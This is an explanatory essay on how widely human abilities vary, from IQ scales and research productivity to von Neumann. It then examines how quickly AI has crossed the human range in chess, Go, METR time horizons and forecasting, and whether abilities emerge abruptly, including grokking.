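The gap between ordinary people and geniuses is easier to study than the one between humans and chimpanzees, because people can take the same tests and databases record what scientists have published. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. In simple skills, people near the top and bottom of a group of a thousand often differ only two- or threefold, while some scientists publish fifty times as fast as others.

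### A rank turned into a number

Psychologists produce IQ scores by giving a test to a large sample of people of similar age and ranking them by their results. They replace each rank with the matching point on a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone who does better than 84% of people gets 115, and someone who does better than 99.9% gets about 146. The scores follow a bell curve because psychologists construct them that way, so the curve doesn't show how ability itself is distributed.

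The conversion also discards the distances between people. If the best person in the sample had solved twice as many problems, they would still rank first and have the same IQ. The number of people also limits the highest possible score. If testers could rank all eight billion people alive, the first would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average, with an IQ of about 195.

An IQ score also describes what someone can do now, which may be less than they could do with more education. Turkheimer, in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, compares the score to the number of suitcases in a car's trunk today, rather than the number that would fit.

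### Narrow and wide ranges

David Wechsler, who later designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, collected about ninety sets of measurements in real units to find out how much people differ. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), he divided the second-highest value in every thousand people by the second-lowest. The ratio was 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.44 for body weight, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a difficult learning test. Wechsler concluded that people differ less than they think, and that a genius has only slightly more ability than other very able people but achieves vastly more with it.

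Some of his ratios depend on the choice of scale. He gave 1.04 for body temperature, but the ratio would be less than 1.01 in kelvins. William Stephenson, who reviewed the book in 1936, objected that the ratio for a mental test depends on its questions and time limit. On an intelligence test that London University gave to about 400 students a year, scores ran from 50 to 400, an eightfold range. If a test is so hard that someone scores zero, the ratio becomes infinite. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100 in one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates.

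Counts of scientific papers have a true zero, and they vary far more than card-sorting performance. William Shockley, a physicist who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted eugenics, reported in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. The logarithm of their publication rate followed a bell curve. In this pattern, called a log-normal distribution, most researchers publish little and a few publish a great deal.

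### How small advantages multiply

Shockley's explanation was that a scientist needs several abilities to publish a paper, and that output depends on those abilities multiplied together. He listed eight: finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, writing adequately, learning from criticism, being determined enough to submit the paper, and persisting with revisions. Someone who is 50% better than average at all eight would produce about 26 times the average output (1.5⁸).

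| Advantage in each of the eight factors | Output compared with the average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 times |
| 25% | 6 times |
| 50% | 26 times |
| 100% | 256 times |

A single weakness can cancel most of this advantage. Someone who is 50% better than average at seven of the factors but has a tenth of the average ability at the eighth produces only 1.7 times the average. As *Leaky Pipelines* explains, multiplying many independent factors tends to give a log-normal distribution, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve.

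Shockley also suggested that invention might depend on how many ideas someone can hold in mind at once. Suppose an invention requires combining four ideas. Someone who can hold only three will never come up with it, while someone who can hold four can consider one group of four at a time, someone who can hold five can consider five groups, and someone who can hold six can consider fifteen. This resembles Cantlon and Piantadosi's argument that a little more memory can bring a new ability.

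But Shockley inferred these factors from the shape of the distribution and did not measure them. Zener (1970) fitted the same data very well with only three factors, which he interpreted as curiosity, intellectual tools and drive. He also noted that Shockley's samples were too small to decide between rival formulas. Readers of *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, an ecologist's blog post, suggested that early success brings a young scientist money, students and collaborators, which lead to more papers. That could produce very unequal output even among people of equal ability.

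### Quantity, luck and the best paper

Simonton thinks the number of papers a scientist publishes is closely linked to their chance of making a great discovery. In his account, scientists can't reliably tell which of their ideas will succeed, so on average each paper has the same chance of being important. The scientists with the most successes therefore also tend to have the most failures.

Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, compared the paper counts and citations of 50 eminent American neurosurgeons. The number of papers correlated at 0.61 with total citations, so it accounted for about 37% of the variation. But six of the surgeons had clearly more citations per paper than nearly all the rest. Michalska-Smith and Allesina (2017), in *And, not or*, compared different years in the careers of members of the US National Academy of Sciences. In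 years when members published more, their most-cited paper did better and their least-cited paper did worse, as one would expect if every paper had the same odds of success.

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues examined the careers of 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. But luck and the number of papers couldn't fully explain the data, because highly cited papers came mostly from people whose other papers also did well. Sinatra and colleagues therefore gave each physicist a personal factor, *Q*, which multiplies the luck of each paper and stays about the same throughout a career. By their estimate, a physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 must write at least 100 papers for the best one to get about 30 citations. With a *Q*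 of 10 and the same number of papers, the best one should get about 250.

If we apply Wechsler's ratio to the distributions that Sinatra and colleagues fitted, the second and the 999th physicist in a thousand would differ about 15-fold in *Q* and about 30-fold in number of papers. The physicists studied all had long careers, so the range among everyone who tries to do research must be wider.

The personal factor, *Q*, accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the logarithm of a single paper's citations, based on the variances that Sinatra and colleagues give. The rest is luck, which here includes anything that differs between papers by the same person, such as topic. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) found a smaller role for luck, slightly over half, across 28 fields in science, film, music and books. But luck largely averages out over a career.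 With the physicists' figures, *Q* would account for about 90% of the differences between people's averages over 50 papers.

In Northeastern University's *New study*, Sinatra said that *Q* describes how the scientific community sees someone's work and may reflect their institution, location or gender, so it shouldn't be treated as a measure of talent. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that the pattern could arise without any differences in talent. Studies of repeated misprints suggest that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists, so a paper may become famous mainly because people have already cited it.

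### Inside the top one percent

Measuring ability before people have careers is a better way to test whether it matters. In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 people. Most of them took the SAT, a US university entrance exam, at about age 13. Because the exam is meant for much older students, it can distinguish between children who would all get nearly full marks on ordinary school tests.

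Some psychologists have proposed that extra intelligence stops helping creativity above a certain level, often put at an IQ of about 120. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008) followed 1,586 people who had been in the top 1% as children, a group that starts at an IQ of about 135 and covers a wide range. Those with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication more than 25 years later, even among people with the same level of degree. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, find little consistent evidence for a threshold, and *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* notes that researchers have reported almost as many different thresholds as there are studies.

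High ability still didn't make great achievement likely. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell) reports that two early groups, totaling about 1,650 people, had produced 7,572 scholarly articles and 681 patents. About 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel and colleagues, 2016) covers 259 people from another talent search whose scores were far rarer, equivalent to an IQ of at least 160. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, 9% had patents and 4.3% had tenure at a research-intensive university. These rates are very high compared with the general population, but 91% of the group had no patent. Their tenure rate was also hardly higher than that of the less selective groups, though those groups were about ten years older when surveyed.

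Schooling and opportunity make it hard to say how much of this success was due to ability. Enrichment programmes supported many of these children after the talent searches found them (Nature, 2016). According to Wai and Brown, participants who had more opportunities in science and maths before university later earned more doctorates and patents, even after partly adjusting for maths ability. But nobody assigned the opportunities at random, and keen children may have looked for them. A 13-year-old's SAT score also depends on how much maths the child has already learned, and universities use such scores to decide whom to admit.

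### Genes, brain size and practice

Genetic differences account for at least half of the differences in adult IQ within rich countries, according to studies of twins and adopted children. The genetic differences involve thousands of DNA variants, each with a tiny effect. A 2018 study of about 270,000 people linked 205 regions of the genome to intelligence, but a score that combined the variants predicted only about 5% of the differences between people in new samples. Most of the known effects seem to be additive, meaning that a variant makes about the same difference whatever other variants a person has.

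Brain size accounts for little of the difference in intelligence between people. Across many studies, its correlation with IQ is about 0.24, which corresponds to roughly 6% of the variation. A person with a larger brain than 84% of people would, on average, have an IQ less than four points above the mean. Einstein's brain weighed about 1,230 grams, which is below the average for a man.

Part of the genetic variation comes from harmful mutations. Every child has several dozen new mutations, and natural selection removes the damaging ones only slowly. Breaking a random part of a machine is more likely to make it worse than adding a random part is to make it better. AI Impacts argues that people would therefore differ in ability no matter how hard it was to improve the human brain, and thinks these differences show little about how hard it is to build better AI. If mutations explain most of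 the differences, a genius may have the ordinary human design with fewer faults.

Practice can produce much larger differences in a narrow skill. Around 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase trained a student to repeat lists of digits. He began with seven, about the usual number, and after some 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79 by grouping the digits into running times and dates. When they gave him letters, he could repeat only about six. Schooling has broader effects. A 2018 analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each extra year raises IQ by about one to five points.

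### Why genius rarely runs in families

The psychologist David Lykken thought that additive effects could not explain genius. He believed it requires a rare combination of traits, such as intelligence, energy and persistence, and that someone who lacks just one of them achieves far less. One of his examples was the racehorse Secretariat, who won the US Triple Crown in 1973 and fathered more than 600 foals, none as fast as he was. Another was the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose parents had little education and whose children did not become great mathematicians.

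Shockley's model can account for this even if the genes for each trait are purely additive. Suppose someone is 50% better than average at all eight factors for entirely genetic reasons, and has a child with an average partner. On average, the child will inherit half of each advantage, or 25%. The child's output would then be about 6 times the average, compared with 26 times for the parent.

Lykken's stronger claim was that a trait can depend on a combination of genes and disappear if one of them is missing. Identical twins share the whole combination, but fraternal twins rarely do, so identical twins should be much more than twice as similar as fraternal twins. IQ doesn't fit this pattern, since its correlation is about 0.85 for identical twins raised together and about 0.6 for fraternal twins. Genius might still fit it, but there are too few twins among geniuses to test this.

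### An IQ of 1,000

The physicist Stephen Hsu has used the additive model to estimate how intelligent a human could be. If 10,000 variants affected intelligence equally, and a coin toss decided whether a person got the better version of each, people would have 5,000 of the better versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average. In 2014 Hsu wrote that such a person would have an IQ of more than 1,000, if the scale still meant anything at that level.

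Breeders have pushed traits with many additive genes far beyond their original range. A 2005 breed of meat chicken was more than four times as heavy at eight weeks as a 1957 breed given the same feed. It is therefore a fair guess that a person could be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

The estimate of 100 standard deviations is much less certain. Geneticists have measured additive effects only in people with a mixture of better and worse variants, and nearly any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Genes that each help a little may do the same job, so that the last thousand add almost nothing. They may also have harmful side effects, just as heavy chickens often have weak legs and hearts. Some variants may also predict high scores because of the homes parents provide, without making the brain work better.

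An IQ of 1,000 has no clear meaning. An IQ score represents a rank among people, and this one would be 60 standard deviations above average, far beyond the rank of the best person in any population that could exist. Even if the genetics were right, we could not infer from the score what such a person could do.

### Was von Neumann different in kind?

Von Neumann so impressed his colleagues that the physicist Hans Bethe wondered if his brain belonged to a species superior to humans. He was famous for his memory, his speed at mental arithmetic and the number of fields he worked in. But most of the evidence is stories told by friends, and he has no known IQ score. He also had an exceptional education. His family in Budapest was rich enough to hire private tutors, and a university mathematician began teaching him when he was about 15. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize,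 was a year ahead of him at the same school.

Von Neumann's best-documented feats suggest that he was faster than other mathematicians at things they could also do. If his mind had been different in kind, he should have had some ability they lacked altogether. In September 1930 he heard Kurt Gödel announce that any consistent system of mathematics rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Within about two months, von Neumann had worked out a second major theorem, that such a system can't prove its own consistency, but Gödel had already found it. Von Neumann had been trying to prove the consistency of mathematics, and had not discovered Gödel's first theorem.

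Von Neumann also made mistakes that others could find. In 1932 he published what he took to be a proof that no deeper theory with hidden variables could reproduce the results of quantum mechanics. Three years later the mathematician and philosopher Grete Hermann pointed out that it relied on an unjustified assumption. Wigner, who knew both von Neumann and Einstein well, thought Einstein's understanding was deeper. Von Neumann published about 150 papers, while the mathematician Paul Erdős published around 1,500.

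The difference between von Neumann and an ordinary person is harder to classify. In *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses*, Hsu and a colleague looked at student records from one American university and found that no student with an SAT maths score below about 600 out of 800 averaged above 3.5 out of 4 in physics and maths courses. This could mean that some people can't master these subjects at all, or that they needed more time or better preparation than the university gave them.

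Understanding a discovery is also much easier than making it. Many undergraduates learn to prove the theorem on two-player games that von Neumann published in 1928, but few could have discovered it. They can learn the proof because, like him, they have language, mathematical notation and the ability to follow a long argument, all of which chimpanzees lack.

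## How quickly does AI pass from ordinary to exceptional human ability?

Von Neumann shared most of his mental equipment with the undergraduates who now learn his theorem. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of Einstein and a "village idiot", and for years he illustrated this in talks with a horizontal line representing intelligence. The line has a mouse near the left end, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot with Einstein just to his right, and it continues far beyond them with no one else marked on it.

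### Two claims in one drawing

Yudkowsky explained the drawing in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that the distance between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny "in the space of brain designs", because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein had at most minor genetic tweaks. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky, who had imagined something like a planet-sized computer at the right-hand end, was speechless.

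The line has no units, and people have used it to make two different claims. One is that a mind could be much more intelligent than the best humans. Yudkowsky thinks so because human brains did not evolve for science, and he compares doing physics with a human brain to building a racing car out of jelly. This claim is not about when anyone will build such a mind.

The other claim is that AI will cross the human range very quickly. Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex post, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, gives an example. If AI reaches the level of an ordinary person on 1 January 2040, the post says, for all we know it could reach Einstein's on 2 January. Yudkowsky had encouraged this view in his debate with Hanson, where he expected an AI to rise far above everything else over weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

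He could be right that there is room for intelligence above the human level even if he is wrong about how quickly AI passes from ordinary to exceptional human ability. We can check only the speed against the history of AI so far.

### A yard full of rocket cars

Katja Grace, who later led the AI Impacts survey of technological leaps, thinks it is a mistake to infer fast AI progress from the similarity of human brains. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) imagines someone with a yard full of rocket cars that look nearly identical, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The owner is also building a car from scratch. Because the cars in the yard are so alike, the owner expects the new car to match the fastest of them soon after it reaches two miles an hour.

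But a rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the design work needed for a fast car, so repairing it takes only an afternoon. Developing a rocket car from the first car that can do two miles an hour might take two centuries. Likewise, a person of low ability may have a damaged copy of a very good brain design, while a weak AI may be badly designed to begin with. As an extreme case, Grace points out that the brain of someone who has just died closely resembles a living brain, yet AI passed the level of a dead human long ago without quickly reaching that of a live one.

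Her argument depends partly on harmful mutations being a major cause of human differences. She allows that these differences would be evidence about engineering if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better mind. AI Impacts adds that if people became much smarter when their brains spent more energy on thinking, that would suggest that scaling up a mind brings large gains.

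The rocket cars show that the similarity of human brains is poor evidence that AI will pass quickly from ordinary to exceptional human ability. The change could still be quick, because an AI might be performing badly due to a fault in a good design, and that fault might take only an afternoon to fix.

### How long the crossing took in the past

Chess has the best record of AI's progress through the human range. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), programs played at a human beginner's level almost as soon as they could play at all, then took about 49 years to pass the best humans. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 800 and the highest human rating is 2,882, so programs gained a little over 40 points a year on average.

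| Task | Part of the human range | Time AI took |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising images | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |
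| *Jeopardy!* (a quiz show) | Lower champion to better than the world champion | 2–3 years |

Every time in the table is far longer than a day, and most are decades. But the short times cover only part of the human range. AI Impacts guesses that AI progress at *Jeopardy!* would have taken at least ten years if measured from a beginner's level. The image test, described in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), compares people before and after practice at sorting pictures into a fixed list of categories. Nearly everyone is already good at recognising objects, so AI had less distance to cover.

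The choice of endpoints matters just as much in Go. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) counts more than 30 years from beginner level to 2017. But no program had beaten a professional in an even game before the autumn of 2015, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, the following March. Measuring from professional level therefore gives a crossing of about six months. Alexander once used Go as an example of how quickly AI moves through the human range, but Grace's longer histories changed his mind.

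A crossing time depends on both the width of the human range and how quickly developers add resources. Suppose that going from beginner to champion at some task takes 25 doublings of computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, roughly as it did for most of the history of computer chess, the crossing takes 50 years. If it doubles every six months, as the training compute of leading AI models has done more recently, the crossing takes twelve and a half years. The decades in the table are therefore good evidence that the human range is wide, but weaker evidence that future crossings will take decades. Most of the examples are also games, as AI Impacts acknowledges.

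### Alexander's explanations

Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's data convincing, and tried to reconcile them. Harmful mutations can explain why people differ, but he thought they didn't solve the main puzzle, since the difference between a mouse and an average person still seemed immensely greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein.

He next suggested that people play chess with brains poorly suited to it. He imagined a child with an expensive gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one in the game out of blocks, but it does only a couple of operations per second. Similarly, if brains evolved for moving through trees, a bad chess player may be using only a small part of the brain's power, and a master may have found a way to use more. Driving is a problem for this idea because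 it draws on the vision and coordination that brains evolved for, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best. Driverless taxis have since become much safer, but that also took years.

Alexander also believed that an AI may be far above humans at some parts of a task and far below them at others, and so come out somewhere in the middle, but he was surprised that the average fell within the human range so often. A reader explained a similar puzzle by saying that people only hold contests between humans and computers at tasks where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like adding up spreadsheets.

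He thought the best explanation was that the human range really is enormous. On an imaginary scale for all animals, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If an AI project took five years to reach the chimpanzee's level and kept gaining four points a year, it would reach the village idiot's level seven and a half years later and Einstein's 37 and a half years after that.

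Alexander invented these numbers to show that the idea is coherent, and they have all the problems of a scale without units. AI would take longer to cross a wide human range. But if evolution produced such a huge range in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, which makes the idea less reassuring. He compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but which engineers can make bigger by adding more hydrogen.

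### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the drawing had been completely wrong to show a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein. Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance", at least partly out of youthful idealism. This puzzled some readers, who had taken the drawing to be about the room above Einstein. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant the time AI needs to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like an Einstein, but he had not changed his mind about the room above Einstein.

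He also thought the error was fairly small, since the delay was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. He added that he had won the one clear bet anyone had offered him on the subject. This seems to be his bet with Christiano on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky had given it at least a 16% chance and Christiano about 8%. Two AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, and it concerns when AI would reach that standard more than how quickly it would cross the range of human ability.

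Five years is still much longer than weeks or hours. People who discussed the concession online gave several explanations for the delay.

One commenter suggested that knowledge can substitute for intelligence. Language models, which learn by predicting huge amounts of text, have absorbed far more facts and methods than any person, and this hides how slowly they learn. Adding knowledge raises performance less steeply than adding intelligence would, so AI moves through the human range gradually. On this view, Yudkowsky's drawing could still be right about intelligence itself. As evidence, the commenter said that a person improves far more from a thousand games of chess or Go than an AI does. Another commenter replied that nobody has tried very hard to make game-playing AI learn from few games, because such programs can easily generate more games by playing against themselves. These programs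 are also perhaps a thousand or more times smaller than a human brain, and larger networks learn more from the same data.

A different explanation, based on the supply of human text, does not fit measured progress. The internet contains a great deal of writing by ordinary people, so imitation quickly takes a model to about their level. Much less text shows how an exceptional person thinks, so progress beyond that level should be much slower. But another participant pointed out that the length of task AI could complete had kept growing at least as fast after developers stopped relying mainly on imitation. If human text set the limit, AI should also have struggled to go beyond what people had already written, yet it has since solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve.

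Others attribute the delay to AI's uneven abilities. AI was already far beyond Einstein in some respects and still below the village idiot in others, so it didn't pass either of them at a single moment. This explanation fits the later evidence best.

### The record to late 2026

The most widely used measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates each task by how long people take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Models usually finish these tasks much sooner than people do.

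The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

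*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The results also depend on which tasks are included. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%.

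Individual steps are even harder to interpret. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes two Claude models, released two and a half months apart, with time horizons of about 5 and 12 hours. Taken literally, these estimates imply a doubling every two months. But the 95% confidence interval for the second model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it may have been barely better than the first or much better.

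Equal multiples of task length also don't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

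The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons are badly misleading about real work. He used data that OpenAI and Google published about AI inside their own companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's doubling time, a factor of 33 is only about a year and a half of progress. More importantly, Naam claims the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. If that continues, AI will take much longer to pass from ordinary to exceptional ability in real research than in tests.

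METR's own results support the same conclusion for tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Forecasting allows a cleaner comparison with exceptional people, because everyone answers the same questions and later events show who was right. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between AI programs and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for teams of the ten best programs.

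| Season | Lead of the professionals, in points per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The professionals' lead grew for most of the first year and then nearly vanished within the next. The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Questions differ between seasons, so the scores are only roughly comparable, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. Even so, the shift was large enough to change the mind of the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people. By August 2026, he thought they were close (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

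Results from ForecastBench, a forecasting test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, give a rough estimate of how long AI took to go from ordinary to skilled human performance. In the first results, from 2024, the best language model did about as well as the median answer from members of the public. About two years later, in July 2026, the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters, de Neufville reports. The full transition probably took a little longer, because the median of many people's answers usually beats a typical individual, so AI had probably passed the ordinary person somewhat before the first results.

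De Neufville noted in August 2026 that language models could now solve important open problems in mathematics. If we accept Yudkowsky's starting point of GPT-4o in May 2024, they took little more than two years to get there from the level of the village idiot. Both crossings took much less time than the one in chess, but much more than a day. They also fall within the five years that Yudkowsky allowed in 2025.

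### The human range as a yardstick

Some forecasters use the width of the human range to define levels of superhuman ability. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, calls an AI a superintelligent researcher when its lead over the best human researcher at an AI company is twice that researcher's lead over the median one.

This avoids defining intelligence in absolute terms, but it still needs a scale. Suppose that with the same computers, the median researcher makes 1 unit of progress a month and the best makes 4. If leads are measured as differences, the best human leads the median by 3, and the superintelligent researcher must lead the best human by twice that, so it makes 10 units a month. If leads are measured as ratios, the best human is 4 times as good as the median, and the AI must multiply that by 4 twice more, so it makes 64. Since people differ twofold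 in some skills and fiftyfold in the number of papers they publish, the choice of what to measure matters at least as much as the choice of scale.

The group's forecasts rely heavily on "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) adjusted their model to match METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. In the model's median case, AI has the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. About five months later, in February 2027, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

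METR's experiment with AI-designed tests is a reason to doubt the starting point. Designing a useful test of AI is a fair measure of research taste, and a median researcher would presumably have produced at least one that METR's staff could use. However, METR tested public models, and AI companies have better unreleased ones. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and that their model may contain errors.

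### Is there a line at all?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the linear scale of intelligence that Yudkowsky, Hofstadter and Alexander all used. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. But there are countless goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, and another equally reasonable one might give it a very different score.

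Changing the weights can change whether a person or an AI ranks higher, even if the abilities of both stay the same. Suppose a person scores 5 on mathematics and 5 on judgement, while an AI scores 9 and 2. If the two skills count equally, the AI is ahead by 5.5 to 5. If judgement counts for 60%, the AI is behind by 4.8 to 5.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities in ways that no human or animal does. They conclude that neither a silly mistake nor a high score on an IQ test shows whether an AI has outstanding general intelligence. IQ tests may predict other abilities in people, but it doesn't follow that they do so in AI.

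Their objection is strongest for systems like today's, which beat nearly everyone at some things and lose to most people at others. It weakens when one mind is better than another at almost everything, because almost any way of weighting the tasks then gives the same ranking. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel can still grant that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure, and Lifland and colleagues can forecast an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks without first deciding how to weight them.

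Because abilities don't all lie on a single line, the time AI takes to pass from ordinary to exceptional human ability varies by skill. AI crossed the human range in arithmetic before most people alive today were born, in chess by about 2007 and in forecasting around 2026. It has not yet crossed it in designing good experiments. The time from the first of these crossings to the last is already more than seventy years, though some recent ones took only two or three.

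## Do AI abilities and AI discoveries appear in leaps?

Time horizons and forecasting scores are averages over many tasks or questions. An average can rise smoothly even if the underlying skills appear abruptly one at a time, and some researchers think this happens as AI models grow. AI has also produced mathematical results in bursts, including more than 300 in one day in October 2026. Judging whether an abrupt new skill or a burst of results is a leap in ability requires looking at what came before it.

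### Abilities that seem to switch on

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases in which language models seemed to gain an ability abruptly as they got larger. They called an ability emergent if large models had it but small ones didn't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. For example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 could barely add or multiply numbers of a few digits, but the version with 13 billion parameters did far better than chance.

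Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that harsh scoring creates most of these leaps. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, the score behaves like the chance of finishing the 50-step task. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. Larger tests showed that small models were slightly better than chance. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported leaps appeared under two scoring rules. The researchers also created leaps on purpose in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh score.

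Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) later found some thresholds that remain even under a smoother score. They compared models by their loss, which measures how badly the models predict text. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level.

Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) found another source of sudden jumps. They trained the same small network many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, most runs either learned the skill or failed almost completely. The share of runs that succeeded rose gradually with network size. But a company that trained only one model of each size would see its models fail until, at some size, one succeeded. That jump in ability would be real, though its timing would be a matter of luck.

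Overall progress can be smooth even if skills arrive one at a time. Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns many separate skills, starting with those it needs most often. Suppose the *n*th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*n*^(1+α). After the model has learned the first *n* skills, its remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α. The error falls smoothly because each new skill reduces it by a small amount, and by less than the skill before.

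So scoring explains many of the leaps that Wei and colleagues listed, but probably not all of them. Developers can sometimes predict the others. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task they could not yet do, and used the results to predict when larger models would be able to do it without the extra training. In the best cases, this worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute as the small ones.

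### Grokking

A single network can also improve abruptly during training. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. A network soon got every training example right but failed on examples it had not seen. If the researchers kept training it, sometimes for a thousand times as long, it suddenly began to get the unseen examples right too, a change they called grokking.

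Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) took such a network apart. Theirs added two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder after division by 113. They found that it treated each number as an angle on a circle and added two numbers by combining rotations, using the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

where *w* sets how far round the circle each step goes. The network used several values of *w* at once, and they agreed only on the right answer.

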